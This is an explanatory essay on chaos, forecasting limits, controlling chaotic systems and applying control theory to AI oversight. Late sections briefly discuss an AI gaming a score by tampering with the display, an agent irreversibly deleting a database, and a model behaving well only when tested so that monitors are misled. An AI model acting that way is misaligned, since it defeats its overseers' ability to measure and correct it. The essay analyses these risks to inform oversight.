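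When Zhang and colleagues did their study, useful weather forecasts for the middle latitudes reached about 10 days ahead, up from 7 days thirty years earlier. They found that cutting the error in the starting state to a tenth would add up to 5 more days. Even tiny differences in the starting state eventually ruined a forecast. For example, the ordinary 15-day forecast missed a severe cold spell in northern Europe in early January 2016. A second forecast, whose starting state differed from the first by far less than any current measurement could detect, predicted slightly warm weather in northern Europe and extreme cold in most of the United States.

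If a tenfold improvement extends the forecast horizon by five days, the horizon formula gives λ = (ln 10)/5, or 0.46 per day, which means that errors double every day and a half. With a constant λ, each further tenfold improvement would add another five days, so forecasters could reach any horizon with enough improvements.

Lorenz's 1969 work suggested that they could not. Errors in small swirls of air double faster than errors in large ones, and they then spread to the larger swirls. So the growth rate depends on the size of the error, and *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026) replaces the single λ with a rate λ(*s*) for errors of size *s*. Suppose, for illustration, that λ(*s*) = *as*^(−*p*) for some positive numbers *a* and *p*, so that smaller errors grow faster. Adding up the time an error spends at each size on its way from δ to Δ gives

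*T* = (Δ^*p* − δ^*p*)/(*ap*).

As δ shrinks towards zero, *T* approaches Δ^*p*/(*ap*). Better instruments would then extend the horizon by less and less, and even an almost perfect measurement would leave it finite. Meteorologists sometimes call this the "real" butterfly effect to distinguish it from ordinary chaos, in which the horizon grows slowly but without limit as measurements improve. In a real fluid, the growth rate stops rising once errors are smaller than the smallest swirls. The original formula then applies again, but λ is so large that extra precision extends the horizon by almost nothing.

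### Month-long forecasts made in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the two-week limit with GraphCast, a forecasting neural network trained on decades of past weather. They chose 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. For each, they ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, calculated how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error, and adjusted those numbers slightly. They repeated this process many times.

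Vonich and Hakim's adjusted starting states cut the forecast error at day 10 by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the dates, they adjusted the starting states using 32 days of weather. Those forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns stayed useful for 27.5 days, by the usual standard of a 0.6 correlation between forecast and observed departures from normal. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary errors in estimating the state of the atmosphere. They argue that such starting states should not exist if fast-growing small errors ruin every forecast within two weeks.

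Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method uses the weather that followed to adjust the starting conditions. This also makes the result hard to interpret, since an adjustment can improve a forecast either by correcting errors in the estimated state of the atmosphere or by cancelling errors in GraphCast. To separate the two effects, Vonich and Hakim ran a different network, Pangu-Weather, from the same adjusted conditions. Its error at day 4 fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast, so much of the improvement seems to have been specific to GraphCast.

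Their follow-up makes the difficulty plainer. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, took 36 dates in 2017 and tried leaving the starting state alone while adjusting GraphCast itself:

| What they adjusted | Reduction in error over ten days |
|---|---|
| Starting state only | 79% |
| Model only | 76% |
| Both | 80% |
| Model only, with a separate correction for each day | 87% |

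If changing the model improves a forecast nearly as much as changing the starting state, the improvement alone is not enough to show that the starting state was wrong. Vonich and Hakim then tested changes to the starting state in Pangu-Weather as well as GraphCast, and kept only those that improved both networks' forecasts. These changes cut GraphCast's error by 31% and Pangu-Weather's by 21%. This is better evidence that the changes corrected real errors in the starting state, though the two networks may share some faults. Vonich and Hakim now say that possible overfitting "raises uncertainty about our earlier interpretation" of the month-long forecasts.

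Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that the AI weather models they examined are chaotic but do not reproduce the very fast growth of very small errors. They attribute this to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. They tested this explanation on an artificial system in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, sampled at widely spaced times, had a Lyapunov exponent about an eighth of the true one. It also forecast the slow variables much better than a network trained on the full data.

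Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions with different time steps, showed a similar pattern. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and the 1-hour version for only 2.0 days. Part of that drop may occur because the 1-hour version takes 24 steps a day and each step can add error. But small errors also grew faster in the 1-hour version, much as they do in models built on the equations of physics.

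A network can forecast better because it has learned the average effect of small motions without having to track them. The slow growth of errors inside such a network does not show that errors grow slowly in the real atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim suggest another interpretation, that small-scale errors have only a weak effect on large-scale weather and the networks correctly ignore them. Their hindcasts do not rule this out, but they do not provide a month-long forecast either. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine current AI models for a simulated year. The models performed well for up to 15 days, but after that they often became unstable, drifted away from realistic conditions or stopped reproducing the seasons.

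### When the data are perfect

Computationally irreducible systems are hard to predict, even for someone who knows the starting state exactly, because there is no real shortcut that avoids computing every step.

A system can be chaotic without being irreducible. If the starting value of the logistic map is written as sin²(θ), each step doubles the angle, so the value after *n* steps is sin²(2^*n*θ). Anyone who knew θ exactly could calculate step 1,000 directly, but nobody can measure θ precisely enough.

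Rule 110, a black-and-white cellular automaton studied by Wolfram, can be hard to predict even when we know its starting row perfectly. At each step, a white cell takes the colour of its right-hand neighbour, and a black cell stays black unless both its neighbours are black. Each cell is either black or white, so we can record the starting row without any rounding. But with a suitable starting row, Rule 110 can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. A shortcut for predicting every row would therefore be a shortcut for every computation. Some rows are still easy to predict. For example, a row of white cells stays white for ever.

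A computer twice as fast can simulate an irreducible system twice as far ahead in the same time, but a faster computer doesn't help when the measurements are too coarse. Forecasters can still predict an irreducible system if their simulation runs faster than the system itself.

Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, found that an irreducible system may become predictable if we ask for less detail. They grouped the cells of an automaton into blocks, gave each block a single new colour, and looked for a new rule that would work on the blocks. For the new rule to be consistent with the original, running the original automaton for several steps and then grouping the cells must give the same picture as grouping the cells first and then applying the new rule.

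A simple automaton shows how some details can be ignored. Each cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black, and white otherwise. After two steps, a cell is black if exactly one of the cells two places away was black at the start, because the effects of the cells in between cancel out. The same rule therefore applies to every second cell at every second step, and those cells can be predicted without knowing the rest.

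Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse rules for automata in all of Wolfram's classes, including at least one irreducible automaton. According to *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008), Rule 110 becomes much simpler and predictable when described this way. However, some coarse rules may themselves be irreducible. A coarse description is also useful only if it keeps what we care about, since painting every block white would pass the consistency test but give no information about the system.

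### Averages, bounds and attractors

People use coarse descriptions all the time. An office contains at least 10^25 molecules of air, and *Prediction* (2010) notes that each follows a chaotic path and becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. The thermostat measures an average over a huge number of them. If *N* molecules vary independently, their average typically varies by a fraction of about 1/√*N*, which for 10^25 molecules is 3 parts in 10 trillion. Office temperatures are uncertain because of windows and weather, and molecular chaos adds nothing noticeable.

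The logistic map has predictable features too. Its value stays between 0 and 1 at every step, however distant. From almost any starting value, about 20% of its values in the long run are below 0.1, another 20% are above 0.9, and the average is 0.5. We can therefore predict that about 200 of the first 1,000 steps will be below 0.1, even though we cannot predict whether step 1,000 will be one of them.

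An attractor is a set of states towards which a system tends from many different starting points. The attractor for a marble in a bowl is the bottom, so we can predict where the marble will end up without knowing its path. A chaotic system can also have an attractor, in which case we can predict that its state will stay on or near the attractor, but not where on it.

Weather forecasters use historical averages when detailed forecasts fail. AI Impacts notes that beyond the prediction horizon, these averages predict the weather better than a detailed model of the atmosphere does. Slowly changing patterns, such as El Niño, can also give information more than a month ahead. *S2S-JEPA* (Dong and Mengaldo, 2026) presents an AI model that forecasts only the slowly varying parts of the weather from two weeks to two months ahead. The model performed about as well as ECMWF's set of physics-based forecasts,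 and better on several measures in weeks 5 and 6.

Forecasts of averages can also fail if the rule behind the averages changes. If we change the 4 in the logistic map to 3.83, the chaos gives way, from almost every starting value, to a repeating cycle of three values, about 0.16, 0.50 and 0.96, and the old statistics no longer apply. AI Impacts similarly suggests that even if someone could forecast the statistics of a brain's behaviour, those statistics might themselves change chaotically.

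### Small changes in language models

Language models can also respond strongly to small changes. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied the layout of prompts, such as spacing and separators, without changing their meaning. The largest difference in accuracy between layouts was 76 percentage points, for LLaMA-2-13B, a small open model of the time. This worst case from an old model is a poor guide to how today's models behave on average.

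A language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But 0.4 + 0.4 is 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. A language model does billions of such additions, and their order can depend on the type of chip and on the batch size, the number of requests the server is handling together.

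Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). They removed deliberate randomness by setting the model to always choose the most likely next token, but still got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the researchers made the model add numbers in the same order regardless of the batch of requests being processed, all 1,000 answers were the same.

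Both birthplaces are correct, so the change of path hardly affected the outcome in this case. In other cases the effect is larger. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested models on reasoning problems while changing the type of chip, the number of chips and the batch size. One model's accuracy varied by up to 9%, and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens. More precise arithmetic greatly reduced the variation.

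In the strict sense, chaos requires tiny differences to grow at a steady average rate, called the Lyapunov exponent, over a long run. The text of a model's answer cannot differ by a tiny amount, because each token is either the same or different. A rounding error usually leaves the choice of token unchanged and so disappears from the text. Occasionally two tokens are almost tied, the error changes which one is chosen, and everything after it may differ. Researchers could measure how much a model's internal numbers amplify a small disturbance, but neither a wide spread of answers nor a large change in accuracy gives a Lyapunov exponent. Ganguly connects drift in long answers with finite prediction horizons, but describes the connection as "illustrative rather than empirical".

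For these models "chaotic" is therefore a loose word for "sensitive", and the horizon formula does not give the number of tokens ahead that anyone can predict. In practice, the models also differ from the weather because engineers can remove the rounding differences by fixing the order of the sums, as He and colleagues did, and a copy of the model will then reproduce the answer exactly. Engineers cannot remove the differences between prompts, because people will keep choosing different words and layouts.

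## Can a system be steered if it cannot be predicted?

Around 1950 the mathematician John von Neumann gave a talk at Princeton about what computers could do for meteorology. The physicist Freeman Dyson later summed it up as "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes* attributes the wording to Dyson, though people often quote it as von Neumann's. By Dyson's account, computers would find the places where the atmosphere was unstable, and aeroplanes carrying smoke generators would then warm or cool the air there by changing how much sunlight it absorbed. Small changes would be enough because the instability would magnify them.

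Dyson thought this was a mistake. In lectures from 1985, quoted in *The Control of Dynamical Systems* (Dubé and Després, 2000), he called chaotic motion "generally neither predictable nor controllable". He reasoned that a small push only moves a chaotic system onto another chaotic path, which is no easier to predict than the old one.

Dubé and Després describe this as the usual view until 1990, when Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published a method for controlling chaos with small pushes. Experimenters soon made it work, and by the end of 1999 researchers had written roughly 1,500 articles on controlling and synchronising chaotic systems. Dyson was right about a single push, but the method uses repeated pushes, each calculated from a new measurement.

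### Holding a chaotic system in place

A chaotic system typically has infinitely many cycles that it would repeat for ever if it started exactly on one of them. These cycles are unstable, like a pencil balanced on its point, so the system never stays on one by itself. But its path keeps coming back close to each of them, and when it does, a weak push has a large effect. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke used these properties as follows:

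1. Choose one of the unstable cycles and find out where it lies.
2. Let the system run until its path happens to come close to that cycle.
3. Measure the deviation from the cycle and adjust one parameter of the system slightly, so that the next state lands on the cycle.
4. Measure and adjust again at every step.

Suppose that the next state depends on the current state *x* and an adjustable parameter *p*. Close to the cycle,

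next deviation ≈ *U* × (deviation now) + *V* × (change in *p*).

*U* is the derivative of the rule with respect to the state, so it measures how strongly a small deviation affects the next one. *V* is the derivative with respect to the parameter *p*. To make the next deviation zero, the controller changes *p* by −(*U*/*V*) times the current deviation.

The logistic map can serve as an example if we let its multiplier vary:

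*x* → *rx*(1 − *x*).

At *r* = 3.9 the map is chaotic. It has a fixed point at 0.7436, which is a cycle of length one because the rule turns 0.7436 into itself. *U* is −1.9 at this point, so a small deviation nearly doubles and switches sides at each step, and *V* is 0.1907. If the state is 0.005 too high, the controller uses the formula to raise *r* by (1.9/0.1907) × 0.005, or about 0.05.

| Step | Deviation if *r* stays at 3.9 | Deviation with control | Change in *r* for the next step |
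|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | +0.050 |
| 1 | −0.0096 | −0.0002 | −0.002 |
| 2 | 0.0179 | less than a millionth | almost none |
| 5 | −0.13 | practically zero | almost none |

The first correction is imperfect because the formula treats a curved function as a straight line, but the next one removes nearly all of the remaining error. After that, the controller hardly has to change *r*. It does have to keep measuring, because the remaining deviation would grow back to about 0.1 within 20 steps if the controller switched off after step 2.

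The controller also has to wait until the state is close to the fixed point. If *r* cannot change by more than 0.05, the formula works only when the state is within 0.005 of that point. In the closely related case of *r* = 4, where we can calculate the long-run statistics exactly, the path comes that close about once in 136 steps. Nobody can predict long in advance which steps those will be, but the controller doesn't need a prediction because it can measure the state and start when it is close enough.

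For a system with two variables, Dubé and Després compare the task to bringing a ball bearing to rest on a saddle. The ball rolls towards the middle from the front and back of the saddle but falls off at the sides. The controller shifts the saddle slightly so that the ball sits on the line that leads to the middle, and the system's own motion carries it there.

People may not need to hold a system at one point to steer it. ThatsMaths' *Can We Control the Weather?* (2022) describes an experiment by Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun on Lorenz's three-equation model of convection. The model's path circles one of two centres for a while and then switches to the other at irregular times, tracing a shape like a butterfly's two wings. Miyoshi and Sun tried to keep the path on one wing without specifying where on the wing it should be. Every eight steps they checked three short forecasts, and if any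 showed a switch, they applied tiny changes to prevent it. The path stayed on the chosen wing at least 80% of the time.

The two wings could stand for two types of weather, such as steady westerly winds and a blocked pattern. But the real atmosphere has far more than three variables, and according to ThatsMaths we are far from being able to deflect a hurricane. Von Neumann's general idea was right for many systems, but controlling the weather, his own example, is not yet possible.

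### How much information steering takes

Each correction depends on a measurement, and some controllers receive very little data. Water, for example, makes fast communication with unmanned underwater vehicles difficult. The data-rate theorem gives the minimum that a controller needs to stabilise a linear system, in which the next deviation is exactly proportional to the current one. Suppose that deviations in different directions multiply by factors λ₁, λ₂ and so on at each step. As Kawan and Yüksel (2019), in *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints*, explain, the controller must receive at least

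*R* = Σ max(0, log₂|λᵢ|)

bits per step. A factor below 1 adds nothing to the total, because deviations in that direction shrink by themselves.

Following one direction shows where the formula comes from. Suppose the controller knows only that the deviation lies within a certain interval. If deviations multiply by 1.9 at each step, as they do near the fixed point above, the interval becomes 1.9 times as wide after one step. A correction can move the interval but can't narrow it. Only new information can narrow it, and one bit (the answer to one yes-or-no question) can at best halve its width. With *R* bits per step, the width multiplies by 1.9/2^*R* at best, so the interval shrinks only if *R* is greater than log₂ 1.9, or about 0.926. Thirteen yes-or-no answers every fourteen steps would be just enough.

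The same growth of errors limits a forecaster, but a controller can receive its information gradually. When *r* is 4, predicting the logistic map 100 steps ahead requires a single measurement of the starting value to about 31 decimal places, or roughly 100 bits. Holding the map at its fixed point for 100 steps also takes about 100 bits, because errors there double at each step. But the controller can receive one bit per step, so none of its measurements has to be nearly as precise as the forecaster's.

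The theorem applies to holding a system near a point. In *Control of chaos with minimal information transfer*, Kawan (2020) instead considers a controller that only has to keep the system within a permitted set, and finds that some instability does not add to the information the controller needs. For example, the logistic map at *r* = 4 is chaotic but never leaves the range from 0 to 1. If that whole range is permitted, the controller needs no information and does not have to act.

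Other systems fall between these extremes. Suppose a rule turns *x* into 3*x* when *x* is at most ½ and into 3(1 − *x*) otherwise, and the controller can then add a correction. Without corrections, any state between ⅓ and ⅔ leaves the range from 0 to 1 at the next step. A list of corrections fixed in advance can keep at most two-thirds of the starting states inside the range for one step, and at most (⅔)^*n* of them for *n* steps. The controller therefore needs at least (3/2)^*n* lists to cover every starting state, and choosing among them takes at least log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits, per step. Errors triple at each step, so holding the system at a point would take log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, per step. The extra bit corresponds to instability that moves the state around inside the range.

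Kawan proves a lower bound of this form for a class of chaotic systems:

bits per step ≥ total instability − instability that does not lead out of the set.

He shows that this bound is exact in two extreme cases, under some further conditions. In one, all of the instability leads out of the set, and in the other, the set contains an attractor that keeps the system inside without control. In cases between these extremes, a controller may need more than the bound. The result still gives mathematical support to the distinction between paths and outcomes, because someone who cares only whether a system stays within a set does not need to know where in the set it is.

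Ashby's law of requisite variety rests on similar counting. Suppose a regulator has 3 possible responses to 12 possible disturbances, and any one response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance. Each outcome can then result from at most 3 of the disturbances, one for each response, so there must be at least 4 different outcomes. To produce the same outcome every time, the regulator would need 12 responses. Kawan and Yüksel start from the equivalent point that a controller with *n* bits of information can distinguish at most 2^*n* states and so choose among at most 2^*n* actions.

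Under Ashby's law, a controller can be simpler than the system it controls, though people sometimes read the law as ruling this out. The law counts only the differences between disturbances that would lead to a bad outcome if the controller ignored them. A thermostat can only switch a heater on or off, but it can regulate a room's temperature in countless kinds of weather because many of them call for the same response, any temperature from 18 to 22 degrees is acceptable, and it acts repeatedly. With a reading every five minutes, it can produce 4,096 different sequences of on and off in an hour.

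### What makes steering fail

A controller never acts on the present state, because measuring, calculating and responding all take time. Claussen and Schuster (2004), in *Improved control of delayed measured systems*, give the consequences for plain proportional feedback, in which each correction is a fixed multiple of the last measured deviation. If the measurement is τ steps old, this method can stabilise a fixed point only when deviations grow by a factor of less than

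1 + 1/τ

per step. The limit is 2 for a measurement that is one step old, 1.5 for two steps and 1.1 for ten. With fresh measurements there is no such limit.

In the logistic example the growth factor is 1.9, so a controller that acts one step late can still succeed, but only narrowly. With the best multiplier, the deviation eventually shrinks by about 5% per step instead of almost disappearing at once. A controller that acts two steps late fails whatever multiplier it uses.

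Claussen and Schuster describe ways around this limit. The controller can wait to measure the effect of each correction before making the next, but the deviation grows during the wait, so the corrections have to be larger. It can also keep a record of its recent corrections and use them with the last measurement to calculate the current state. This works for any growth factor, at least close to the fixed point. But the first correction is based on an old measurement, so the system has to be much closer to the target when control begins. For a growth factor of 1.9 and a delay of five steps, it has to be about 25 times as close.

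A controller therefore still has to predict the system, but only across its own delay, whereas a forecaster has to predict it all the way to the date of interest. If the delay is longer than the prediction horizon, this kind of feedback cannot work.

A controller may also be too weak. If the largest possible change in *r* is 0.005 instead of 0.05, the state has to come ten times as close to the fixed point before control can start, and the average wait is ten times as long. Even with a limit of 0.05, an outside shock that moves the state by more than about 0.005 in one step pushes it out of the range where the formula works, and the controller may have to wait for the state to come close again.

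Some systems have no suitable parameter to adjust, and some leave the desired region and do not return. Slíz, Süli and Kovács (2015), in *Control of chaos in the vicinity of the Earth–Moon L5 Lagrangian point*, simulated a spacecraft near L5, a point that forms an equilateral triangle with the Earth and the Moon. The Sun's gravity makes motion around this point chaotic, and an uncontrolled spacecraft drifted away after about 300 days. The system's only parameters are the masses of its bodies, which engineers cannot change, so the researchers could not directly apply the method of Ott, Grebogi and Yorke.

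Slíz and colleagues kept a simulated spacecraft near L5 by adding a small thrust for about 30 days, starting on day 66. They found a suitable thrust by running dozens of tests. The burn had to begin well before the spacecraft would have escaped, and braking never worked. This kind of steering requires simulating the motion months ahead, which is possible for a spacecraft but not for the weather.

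A controller can also fail because its model is wrong, though a rough model may be enough. In the logistic example, the ideal correction is about 10 times the deviation, but any multiple from about 5 to 15 shrinks the deviation. An engineer who is wrong about the system's response by 40% can therefore still succeed. For a simplified version of the method, Dubé and Després suggest adjusting the multiple by trial and error until the system settles. An error in direction is much more serious. An engineer who thought that raising *r* would lower the next value would apply every correction backwards, and the deviation would grow by a factor of 3.8 per step, twice the factor without control.

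Systems with many unstable directions combine several of these difficulties. The controller needs the sum of the bits required for each direction, as well as information about how its pushes affect each one. Waiting for the state to approach the target by itself also becomes impractical. If, for example, the path is close enough to the target 1% of the time in each of five independent directions, it will be close in all five at once only 1 step in 10 billion. The controller therefore needs pushes strong enough to bring the state to the target.

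### What network controllability shows

Much of the work on larger systems treats them as networks, in which each node is a component and each link is one component's influence on another. Engineers call a system controllable if suitable inputs can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. Liu and Barabási (2016), in *Control Principles of Complex Networks*, illustrate this with a person balancing a stick on her palm. Moving her hand changes how fast the stick falls, which changes its position, so one input affects both. Near the upright position, the stick is controllable.

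For a linear system with *N* variables, d*x*/d*t* = *Ax* + *Bu*, the matrix *A* describes how the variables affect one another and *B* describes which of them the inputs *u* reach directly. The system is controllable exactly when the matrix

[*B*, *AB*, *A*²*B*, …, *A*^(*N*−1)*B*]

has rank *N*. The first block covers the directions that the inputs push directly, the next covers those they reach through one link, and so on. Between them, the blocks have to cover every direction.

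Structural controllability extends this test to networks whose links are known but the strengths of those links are not. Researchers can use it to calculate the smallest number of nodes that need their own input, called driver nodes. A chain of eleven nodes, where each influences only the next, needs one driver, at the start. A network in which one hub influences ten followers needs ten, because inputs to the hub cannot move the followers independently. If the hub affects one follower twice as strongly as another, every input to the hub moves the first twice as far as the second.

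These results show that people can sometimes steer a large system by acting on a few parts of it. How many parts they need to act on depends on the pattern of links, and can also be sensitive to details of the model. If each follower also fades back towards zero at a different rate, the hub alone can in principle control all ten. A modeller who leaves out the fading would conclude that ten drivers are needed instead of one.

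"Controllable" also means only that suitable inputs exist, and they may be far larger than anyone can apply. For example, if two followers fade at almost the same rate, the controller needs enormous inputs to the hub to move them apart. The system may also pass through dangerous states on the way. Finally, the basic test applies to linear systems, and most large networks are close to linear only near a balance point.

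Liu and Barabási say that using a system's full equations requires an accurate map of its links, the rules by which its components interact, and the values of its parameters. For most complex systems, at least one of these is missing. In 2016, the available maps of protein interactions in human cells covered less than 20% of the possible interactions. Engineers may be able to map a communication network accurately but lack equations for its behaviour. Liu and Barabási still think people can answer many basic questions about control without the complete equations. This is plausible, since they define a system as controllable only if it can be made to reach every state, and most people who want to control a system only want to keep it out of bad states.

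### The dispute over pinball

In the debate about advanced AI, chaos has been used to argue that there are limits to what any intelligence can do. The pinball calculation led its author to conclude that a player who cannot predict the ball cannot plan a strategy that works consistently. On this view, chaos limits the skill of even an extremely intelligent player.

The author also observed that professional players catch the ball with the flippers and then aim it carefully at a ramp that scores points and returns the ball. They do well by keeping the ball out of the chaotic parts of the table. A critic cited this as an example of people playing consistently well without predicting twelve bounces. Another participant objected that such players avoid the unstable process rather than control it. The critic replied that control usually consists of this kind of avoidance.

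The critic argued that speed of control, quality of prediction and force of intervention can generally substitute for one another. The plasma in a fusion reactor is extremely unstable, but fast control systems, which need not be very intelligent, can act on it before small disturbances grow large. In some cases a controller need not measure anything. A rigid pendulum will stand upright if its pivot vibrates up and down fast enough, although the vibration does not depend on which way the pendulum is leaning.

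The horizon formula makes this trade-off exact for a simple case. Suppose a player can measure the ball's position to within δ and can still rescue it when it is Δ off course, and that errors grow fivefold per bounce. The number of bounces *m* that she can allow between corrections has to satisfy

5^*m*δ ≤ Δ.

If Δ is 2 cm and δ is a tenth of a millimetre, she has to correct the ball at least once every three bounces. If her measurements are ten times worse, she has to correct it after every bounce. If she could measure to the width of an atom, she could wait eleven bounces. The prediction horizon is the longest gap she can leave between corrections, and it does not limit how long she can keep the ball in play.

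However, the three are not equally good substitutes. A player who corrects the ball half as often must square the ratio Δ/δ to compensate, so extra precision or force lets her wait only slightly longer between corrections. No amount of precision helps if the ball is among the discs and she cannot touch it for twenty bounces. The critic is right that the calculation sets no general limit on skill, but the reply holds only if the controller can reach the system often enough.

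The critic also suggests that a player who only wanted a high score could reprogram the machine, steer the ball with magnets or put a false number over the display. Chaos theory rules out none of these, but none is what the game's designers intended. An AI system told to maximise the score might do the same, so the critic's argument makes such a system look more capable and less safe.

If chaos ruled out planning by making the world unpredictable, human planning would also fail, yet it often succeeds. Defenders of the argument from chaos would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities that planners can use. Go better supports the view that there is a limit to what intelligence can overcome, since a perfect player would still lose to an average one who started with enough extra stones. But this doesn't show where the limit lies in any other task, and in Go it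 turned out to be far above the best human players.

The dispute was about whether an AI could steer an unpredictable world. If chaos alone does not prevent that, it does not prevent people from steering an unpredictable AI either. They would still need to measure the right things, act quickly enough and have enough influence over the AI.

### Control theory applied to AI

In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that researchers should make formal control theory central to AI alignment. He complains that much alignment research consists of observations about particular models, which are hard to generalise or compare. He proposes sorting methods of control into ten layers, from hardware through training and model behaviour to the surrounding institutions, so that researchers can work out how a measure in one layer affects the others.

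A toy model shows what he has in mind. Let *w* be the list of numbers inside a neural network, *u* the change that developers make to them at each training step and *y* some score of the model's behaviour, such as how toxic its answers are. Perrier assumes that

*w*(next) = *w* − *u* + noise

*y* = *c* · *w* + noise,

where *c* describes how each number affects the score. The developers want to keep *y* close to a target without making large changes. They cannot see *w* exactly when the model is in use, so they estimate it from the scores with a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements over time. For systems of this kind, control theory supplies the best estimator and the best rule for making changes. Engineers can design the two separately, and together they are still optimal.

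The mathematics is sound, but the model leaves out most of what makes AI hard to control. The numbers in *w* change only through noise and deliberate adjustment, so the growth factor is 1. Log₂ 1 is zero, so the controller has no instability to overcome. The score is also a fixed linear function of *w*, whereas in a real network the effect of changing one number depends on the others and on the prompt. Perrier's separate rule for controlling *w* penalises its distance from an ideal setting *w**, so developers could use the rule only if they already knew the setting they need a controller to find.

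Developers have one advantage over most controllers, which is that they can calculate how a small change in each of a model's numbers would affect a given score on a given set of prompts. A meteorologist can only estimate how a push would affect next week's storm. Training relies on this calculation, which gives developers a good equivalent of *V*. Finding a score that measures what they want is harder, since a model can make its answers less toxic by refusing to answer harmless questions.

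Perrier responds to critics who say that models with billions of parameters are too complex for control theory, that their most important behaviour emerges from interactions no equation captures, and that the calculations would take too long. He says control theory has tools for uncertain systems. Robust control, for example, looks for a controller that works for every system within stated bounds, and model predictive control plans only a short way ahead and then replans. These tools answer the claim that a controller needs a perfect model, and so does the logistic map example, where a rough multiple was enough. But robust control's guarantee holds only if the real system lies within the bounds, and somebody has to justify those bounds for a language model that may receive any prompt.

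Others object that formal methods need a precise objective, and that a system optimising a precise measure will tend to exploit the measure's flaws. Perrier replies that every approach based on optimisation has this problem, and that methods designed for the worst case can allow for attempts to game the measure. Perrier's first point is a concession that control theory doesn't solve the problem, and worst-case methods help only with kinds of gaming that someone has included in the model.

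Two further objections are that researchers should instead study the internal mechanisms of models, or learn from experiments and gradual deployment. Perrier regards both kinds of work as compatible with his proposal. Studies of a model's mechanisms could identify variables for a controller to measure, and control theory could help developers decide when and how to adapt to what they learn from deployment. This seems reasonable, but it means that researchers need the results of that work before they can use control theory to conclude much about a real model.

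The counting arguments may carry over to AI agents better than the equations do. Suppose an agent takes 600 actions an hour and a supervisor answers yes or no to ten of them. She gives it ten bits an hour, which is enough to choose among at most 1,024 courses of action. The data-rate theorem does not cover such an agent, because its states are not numbers that grow by a fixed factor, but the limit on her choices holds for any system. Kawan's result suggests that closing off ways out of the permitted set reduces the supervision the agent needs, even if its behaviour remains just as hard to predict. If the agent works on copies of files that she can restore, and cannot send anything outside, then most of its unpredictable actions cannot lead out of the permitted set, and ten answers an hour may be enough.

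The method of Ott, Grebogi and Yorke applies less well to agents, because it depends on catching a deviation while it is small. An agent can irreversibly delete the only copy of a database in one action, with no smaller deviation beforehand to correct. Feedback can prevent this only if the check comes before the action. A long task also may never return to a state near the desired one, so a supervisor cannot rely on waiting for such a state before stepping in.

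Measurement may be the weakest part of controlling such a system. A Kalman filter assumes that the errors in its measurements are random, but a model that behaves well only when people are testing it would produce errors that all point the same way. Perrier suggests game theory for such cases, with equations in which each side's best strategy depends on the other's. To solve them, developers have to write down what each side is trying to achieve, but they do not know this for an AI system that may be deceiving them.

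## Why do interventions in complex systems have unintended effects?

A complex adaptive system has many interacting parts that change in response to each other and to attempts to influence them. Drivers, traders and bacteria all adapt in this way, so a measure that worked last year may do nothing this year. In the logistic map, by contrast, raising *r* by 0.01 has the same effect the thousandth time as the first.

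Adaptation and sensitivity make systems difficult to control for different reasons. A controller who measures a sensitive system often enough can correct small errors before they grow. But if the system also adapts, each correction can change how it responds to the next one.

### How a wider road can slow everyone down

One argument in AI safety research is that complex adaptive systems are hard to control and that neural networks are such systems. One of its examples is a city that builds roads to relieve congestion but ends up with more of it. A small model with invented numbers shows how this can happen.

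Every morning 10,000 people travel into a city by car or train. The road slows down as it fills:

car time = 20 + 20 × (drivers ÷ road capacity).

The rail company runs fewer trains when it sells fewer tickets, so its passengers wait longer:

train time = 34 + 36,000 ÷ passengers.

At first the road has a capacity of 4,000. With 4,000 people driving and 6,000 on the train, both journeys take 40 minutes and nobody has a reason to switch. Then the city widens the road to a capacity of 5,000.

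| | Drivers | Minutes by car | Minutes by train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the widening | 4,000 | 40 | 40 |
| Opening day | 4,000 | 36 | 40 |
| After 1,000 people have switched | 5,000 | 40 | 41.2 |
| After 1,500 people have switched | 5,500 | 42 | 42 |

A planner who assumed that people would keep their habits would predict 36 minutes, and would be right on opening day. But train passengers can now save four minutes by driving, so some of them switch. By the time the road is as slow as before, the rail company has cut its service, and people keep switching until everyone takes 42 minutes.

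Two feedback loops produce this result. In the first, more drivers slow the road, which discourages others from driving. If the train had always taken 40 minutes, this loop alone would have cancelled the benefit exactly, and 5,000 people would have driven, with each journey taking 40 minutes. The second loop is positive, meaning it reinforces a change instead of opposing it. Fewer passengers lead to fewer trains, which lead to even fewer passengers. This loop makes the journey slower than it was before.

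The size of the intervention also matters in an unexpected way. If the city widens the road to a capacity of 6,000 instead of 5,000, driving is quicker than the train however many people switch, so the train loses all its passengers and 10,000 drivers take 53 minutes each.

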